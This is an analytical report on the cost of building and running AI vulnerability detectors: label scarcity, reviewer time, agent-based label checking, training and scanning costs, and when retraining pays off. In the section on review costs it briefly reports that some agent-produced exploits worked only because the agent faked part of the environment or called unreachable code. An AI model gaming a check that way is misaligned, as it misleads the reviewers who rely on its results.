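*A Manually-Curated Dataset of Fixes to Vulnerabilities of Open-Source Software* (2019) covers 205 projects, 178 of which have only one known flaw. *CVEfixes* (2021) has 5,365 CVEs from 1,754 projects, or about three per project, but the counts vary widely. The image library ImageMagick has 157, and Linux has roughly six times as many. Heavy fuzzing raises the number of known flaws per project only somewhat. *From Trace to Line* (2025) counts 4,993 flaws in ARVO, a collection built from OSS-Fuzz reports, but nearly half of its 288 projects have between two and five.

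DiverseVul, the dataset from Chen and colleagues, has 7,514 security fixes from 797 projects. Ten projects account for 45% of them, and the other 787 average about five each.

Steenhoek and colleagues found that deep-learning detectors needed roughly 1,050 to 2,100 vulnerable examples to perform well. Each fix in the DiverseVul dataset supplies an average of 2.5 functions labelled vulnerable, so 1,050 examples would take about 416 fixes. Only the main Linux repository has that many (1,458), and ImageMagick is second, with 330. Many of the labels are also wrong. Detectors that have already learned from other programs' flaws might need fewer examples from the target program, but Steenhoek and colleagues did not study such detectors.

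### Finding and checking examples

Suppose a team wants 100 examples of vulnerable functions but has no known flaws to start from, and 0.5% of its functions are vulnerable. If it picks functions at random, it has to read about 100 / 0.005 = 20,000 of them. At five minutes each, that takes 1,670 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

Five minutes is an optimistic estimate. For *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022), two reviewers spent 120 hours checking 317 functions, or about 11 minutes per review. For Risse and colleagues, two reviewers checked 300 functions and took about 15 minutes per review, if their total of 150 hours covers both people. Risse's reviewers could also see the fix, which showed them where to look. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 20,000 functions once would take 5,000 hours.

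Reviewers also overlook 47% of the defects in code they inspect, according to an estimate cited in *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (Yu, Theisen and colleagues, 2018). At that rate, the team would have to read nearly 38,000 functions to find its 100 examples.

Active learning reduces how much code people have to read by using a model to choose what they read next. Reviewers check some files, the model trains on their verdicts and ranks the rest, and the reviewers continue from the new ranking. The ranking can start with the files predicted most likely to be vulnerable, which finds flaws quickly, or those with the least certain predictions, which improves the model faster.

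Yu and colleagues simulated this on 28,750 Firefox source files, of which 271 had known vulnerabilities. Their tool found 80% of the vulnerable files after reviewers had read 10% of the code, and 95% after 20%. To reach 80%, reviewers read about 13 files for each vulnerable one, compared with 106 if they had read files at random. If the same eightfold reduction applied to the team's functions, its 1,670 hours would fall to about 210.

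The simulation counted only known flaws, so the tool got no credit for finding unreported ones. It also assumed at first that reviewers never miss a flaw. When Yu and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers miss half of the flaws and added double-checking, the tool found 81% of the vulnerable files with effort equal to reading 39% of the code once. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a review of methods that reduce the number of labels needed, warns that researchers often test these methods on data like the training data, so the reduction may not carry over to other projects.

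A project with a long history can label data much faster by starting from its past fixes. *SPI* (2021) reports labelling 40,523 commits in about 600 hours, or 53 seconds each. *Devign* (2019) also reports about 600 hours, for four professional researchers labelling commits from four projects, including Linux and FFmpeg. Risse and colleagues confirmed fewer than half of the Devign labels they sampled, possibly because the labelling was so fast. *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2024) reports that researchers spent 90 hours on 1,604 files from OpenSSL and FFmpeg, or about three and a half minutes per file. They excluded the other projects in their source data because each had fewer than 20 fixes that people had labelled.

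### Letting agents check the labels

Agents can now do much of this checking. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had Claude Opus 5.0 re-examine all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, the agent rebuilt the program from before and after the fix, tried to construct an input that triggered the flaw, and ran that input on both versions.

For example, one commit in the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. The agent found an input that made one of them write past the end of a buffer. The other three ran without faults, and the commit had only added debugging messages to them.

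The agent confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0%, and reached no decision on nearly all of the rest. Two human experts reviewed a sample of 581 without knowing the agent's verdicts. They agreed with at least 90% of its confirmations and at least 92% of its corrections in every dataset.

When Zhang and Chen corrected the test labels without retraining the detectors, F1 fell for all five detectors on both BigVul and DiverseVul. Retraining on corrected labels then raised F1 for four of the five on each dataset. This is good evidence that a team should clean its labels before training on them, though the experiment didn't test transfer to new projects.

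Examples backed by working exploits used to be rare. Nong and colleagues describe a benchmark whose makers processed 448 CVEs and kept only 23 cases with working exploits. But the agent in *VulValidate* starts from a known fix, so it cannot supply examples for a project with no known fixes. An agent that can build an input that triggers an old flaw might also be more useful looking for new ones.

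### Training is cheap, and testing is not

Training usually costs far less than labelling. A full update of a neural network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data. Low-rank updates, often called LoRA, cut this to about four by freezing the original weights. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices and uses

W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096

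B and A together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. This saves enough memory that a model with 7 billion parameters can fit on one GPU during training.

Suppose a team trains on 10,000 functions, goes through them three times, and has a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. These are estimates from the arithmetic above, and real runs would probably be slower:

| Model | Tokens per function | Operations | GPU time |
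|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, 125 million parameters, full update | 512 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes |
| 7 billion parameters, low-rank update | 2,367 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 hours |

At $3 per GPU hour, the larger model costs about $17 to train. Even ten trial runs would cost less than two hours of a security engineer's time.

Retraining may not improve a model much. *To Err is Machine* (2024) reports results for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 after adapter fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Training on PrimeVul made the model slightly worse on balanced test data and 1.2% better on imbalanced data. PrimeVul covers many projects, so training on one project's own flaws could still produce a larger gain.

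Older research favours a project's own data. *Learning from What We Know* (2020) says that predictions between projects do not work, and cites a study in which models for 11 of 20 apps were too specific to use on others. Yu and colleagues cite another study in which reviewers using a model from a different project had to read 36% of the files to find 70% of the vulnerabilities. Their own tool, which learned only from Firefox, required reading 8% of the files to find the same share. The programs and methods differ, so the comparison is rough.

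No one seems to have directly measured how many known flaws a project needs before its own model beats a general one. A researcher could measure this by fine-tuning a general detector on 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 flaws from a single project and testing each version on that project's later flaws. The answer would probably vary a lot between projects.

The team also has to find out whether its new model is any good. To measure recall to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a recall near 50%, it needs about

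n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

vulnerable functions that it has kept out of training. The 100 examples that took 1,670 hours to find would therefore be just enough for the test, with almost none left to train on.

The team also has to repeat this work over time. In Lu and Lagaisse's test, even detectors trained on older Linux and Chromium code did badly on newer flaws from the same two programs. But new labels arrive slowly. A project that fixes ten flaws a year gains about ten new test cases. If the detector finds six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 26% to 88%, so the team would find it hard to tell whether the detector had become worse.

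### Paying for a general-purpose model instead

A general-purpose model needs no labels from the target program, but the team pays for every scan. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, measured prompt lengths for four inexpensive models. A prompt with one C function averaged 2,367 tokens, and adding the functions it calls, or those that call it, roughly doubled that. Reading 10,000 C functions one at a time would cost between $6 and $24 at the models' March 2026 prices of $0.25 to $1.00 per million input tokens. The models' answers would cost extra, at four to eight times the input price per token.

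Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 97.6% of the functions in this study when given each one alone. But every function was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The study is therefore much better evidence for the token counts than for using these models as detectors.

Agents that search a program and test their suspicions cost more. Korda and Evron (2026) describe one such system, *OpenAnt*, from their employer, Knostic. It first follows calls from the places where outside input enters a program and discards every function that such input cannot reach. In OpenSSL, this cut 15,232 functions to 390. The models then flagged 28 of these, kept three after simulating an attacker, and reproduced one. The scan cost $443. Scanning eight projects cost $1,461 in total and reproduced 144 findings, at about $10 each. The same scans would have cost about $23,700 without the filter,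 but the system misses any flaw in code that the filter wrongly discards.

Small packages are far cheaper. Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, spent an average of $0.089 per JavaScript package looking for four types of flaw. To check whether their agent relied on remembered code, they renamed variables and functions and removed comments in 143 packages. The agent produced valid exploits for 108 packages before the changes and 107 after. The lost exploit was for lodash, where the agent searched more than 1,000 files without useful names to guide it. The agent does not seem to need familiar code, at least for small packages.

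The choice of agent software can affect cost as much as the choice of model. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, ran several agents on the same ten CyberGym tasks. With the same DeepSeek model, OpenCode triggered a crash in all ten tasks for $8.58, while Cybench did so in five for $49.34. Across all runs, the agents used 43% of their tokens to find and understand code. Costs also vary among other systems. *Antaeus* (2026) reports a cost of about $27 per detected vulnerability, compared with $58 for a baseline agent, and the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge averaged about $152 per task.

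### Review costs more than the model

A person still has to check what the model reports. Suppose that checking a report takes 15 minutes, as in the study by Risse and colleagues, and that the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, or $25 per report. The scans by Li and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues then give these costs for each real flaw:

| System | Model fees per real flaw | Reports checked per real flaw | Review cost per real flaw |
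|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, current projects | $3.69 | 1.3 | $31 |
| Claude Code, current projects | $8.29 | 4.7 | $117 |
| Ni and colleagues' agent, new packages | $0.64 | 2.3 | $58 |

Claude Code was cheaper than Codex per warning ($1.77 against $2.93), but more of its warnings were false, so it cost more per real flaw. The third row uses the average fee across all packages in the study. In that row, the agent produced exploits for 84 of 260 recently released packages, and people judged 36 of the exploits valid. Many of the others worked only because the agent had faked part of the environment or called internal code that an attacker could not reach.

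Review is the larger cost in every row, by a factor of at least eight, and it is also harder to reduce. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Reviewers' wages are not falling, and Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed candidates suggests that reviewers are already the bottleneck.

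### When retraining pays for itself

Let N be the number of programs, k the number of scans per program each year, and v the cost of reviewing one report. Keeping a specialised model for one program costs F a year, which covers labels, training and testing. Each scan costs m₁ in machine time and produces a₁ reports with the specialised model, and m₂ and a₂ with the general one. The yearly totals are

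Specialised: N × [F + k(m₁ + a₁v)]

General: N × k(m₂ + a₂v)

They are equal when

k = F / [(m₂ − m₁) + v(a₂ − a₁)]

If the bottom line of the formula is zero or negative, retraining never pays off. The number of programs, N, cancels out because every program needs its own labels, so adding programs raises both costs by the same factor and doesn't change which is smaller. The formula also assumes that both systems find the same flaws.

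Suppose a team wants 1,050 confirmed examples from one large codebase with as many functions as OpenSSL and a long history of security fixes. If 57% of candidates are confirmed, the team has to check about 1,840. Two reviewers, each spending 15 minutes per candidate, would need 920 hours in total, or $92,000. With that spread over five years, and another 50 hours a year for new labels and testing, F is about $23,400 a year. OpenSSL has only 261 fixes in DiverseVul, so it would probably not provide enough examples. For the thousand small libraries, suppose the team spends one hour a year on each.

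| | One large codebase | Each of 1,000 small libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model, per year (F) | $23,400 | $100 |
| General model, per scan (m₂) | $443 | $0.089 |
| Specialised model, per scan (m₁) | $4 | Almost nothing |
| Break-even if both produce equally many reports | 53 scans a year | 1,120 scans a year |

Retraining for the large codebase would break even at about one full scan a week. But a team that scans weekly would normally scan only the code that has changed. If a tenth of the code has changed each time, the break-even point rises to more than 500 scans a year. If model prices fell by a factor of 13, the effect would be similar.

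False alarms can change the result much more. The specialised model saves $439 per scan in fees, but reviewing 18 extra false alarms would cancel that saving. Across 15,232 functions, 18 false alarms is a false-positive rate of about 0.12%. Chen and colleagues' best detector had a rate of 3.5%, which would produce about 530 false alarms and cost over $13,000 to review. A specialised model would need a far lower rate than that for its savings on fees to matter. If it produced 50 fewer false alarms per scan than the general model, it would break even at 14 scans a year.

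Retraining makes little sense for the libraries. Scanning all 1,000 once costs $89, while one hour of labelling for each costs $100,000 and would rarely turn up enough flaws to train on. If the libraries resembled the packages that Ni and colleagues scanned, the agent would produce about 320 exploits, which would take 81 hours to check. A random thousand would probably produce fewer, because Ni and colleagues picked packages containing risky code patterns. Sharing one detector across all 1,000 would spread the training cost, but the detector would have to work on libraries it was not trained on.

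A team can also adapt a general-purpose model to a program without training it. One way is to give it a list of the project's memory functions. In the tests by Li and colleagues, such a list helped agents find more leaks. Even if the list took a full day to write, it would cost $800. Lu and Chen built a tool that keeps an agent's notes on how input travels through the program, so the agent doesn't have to work this out repeatedly. On 20 tasks, the tool cut total costs by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without lowering their success rates.
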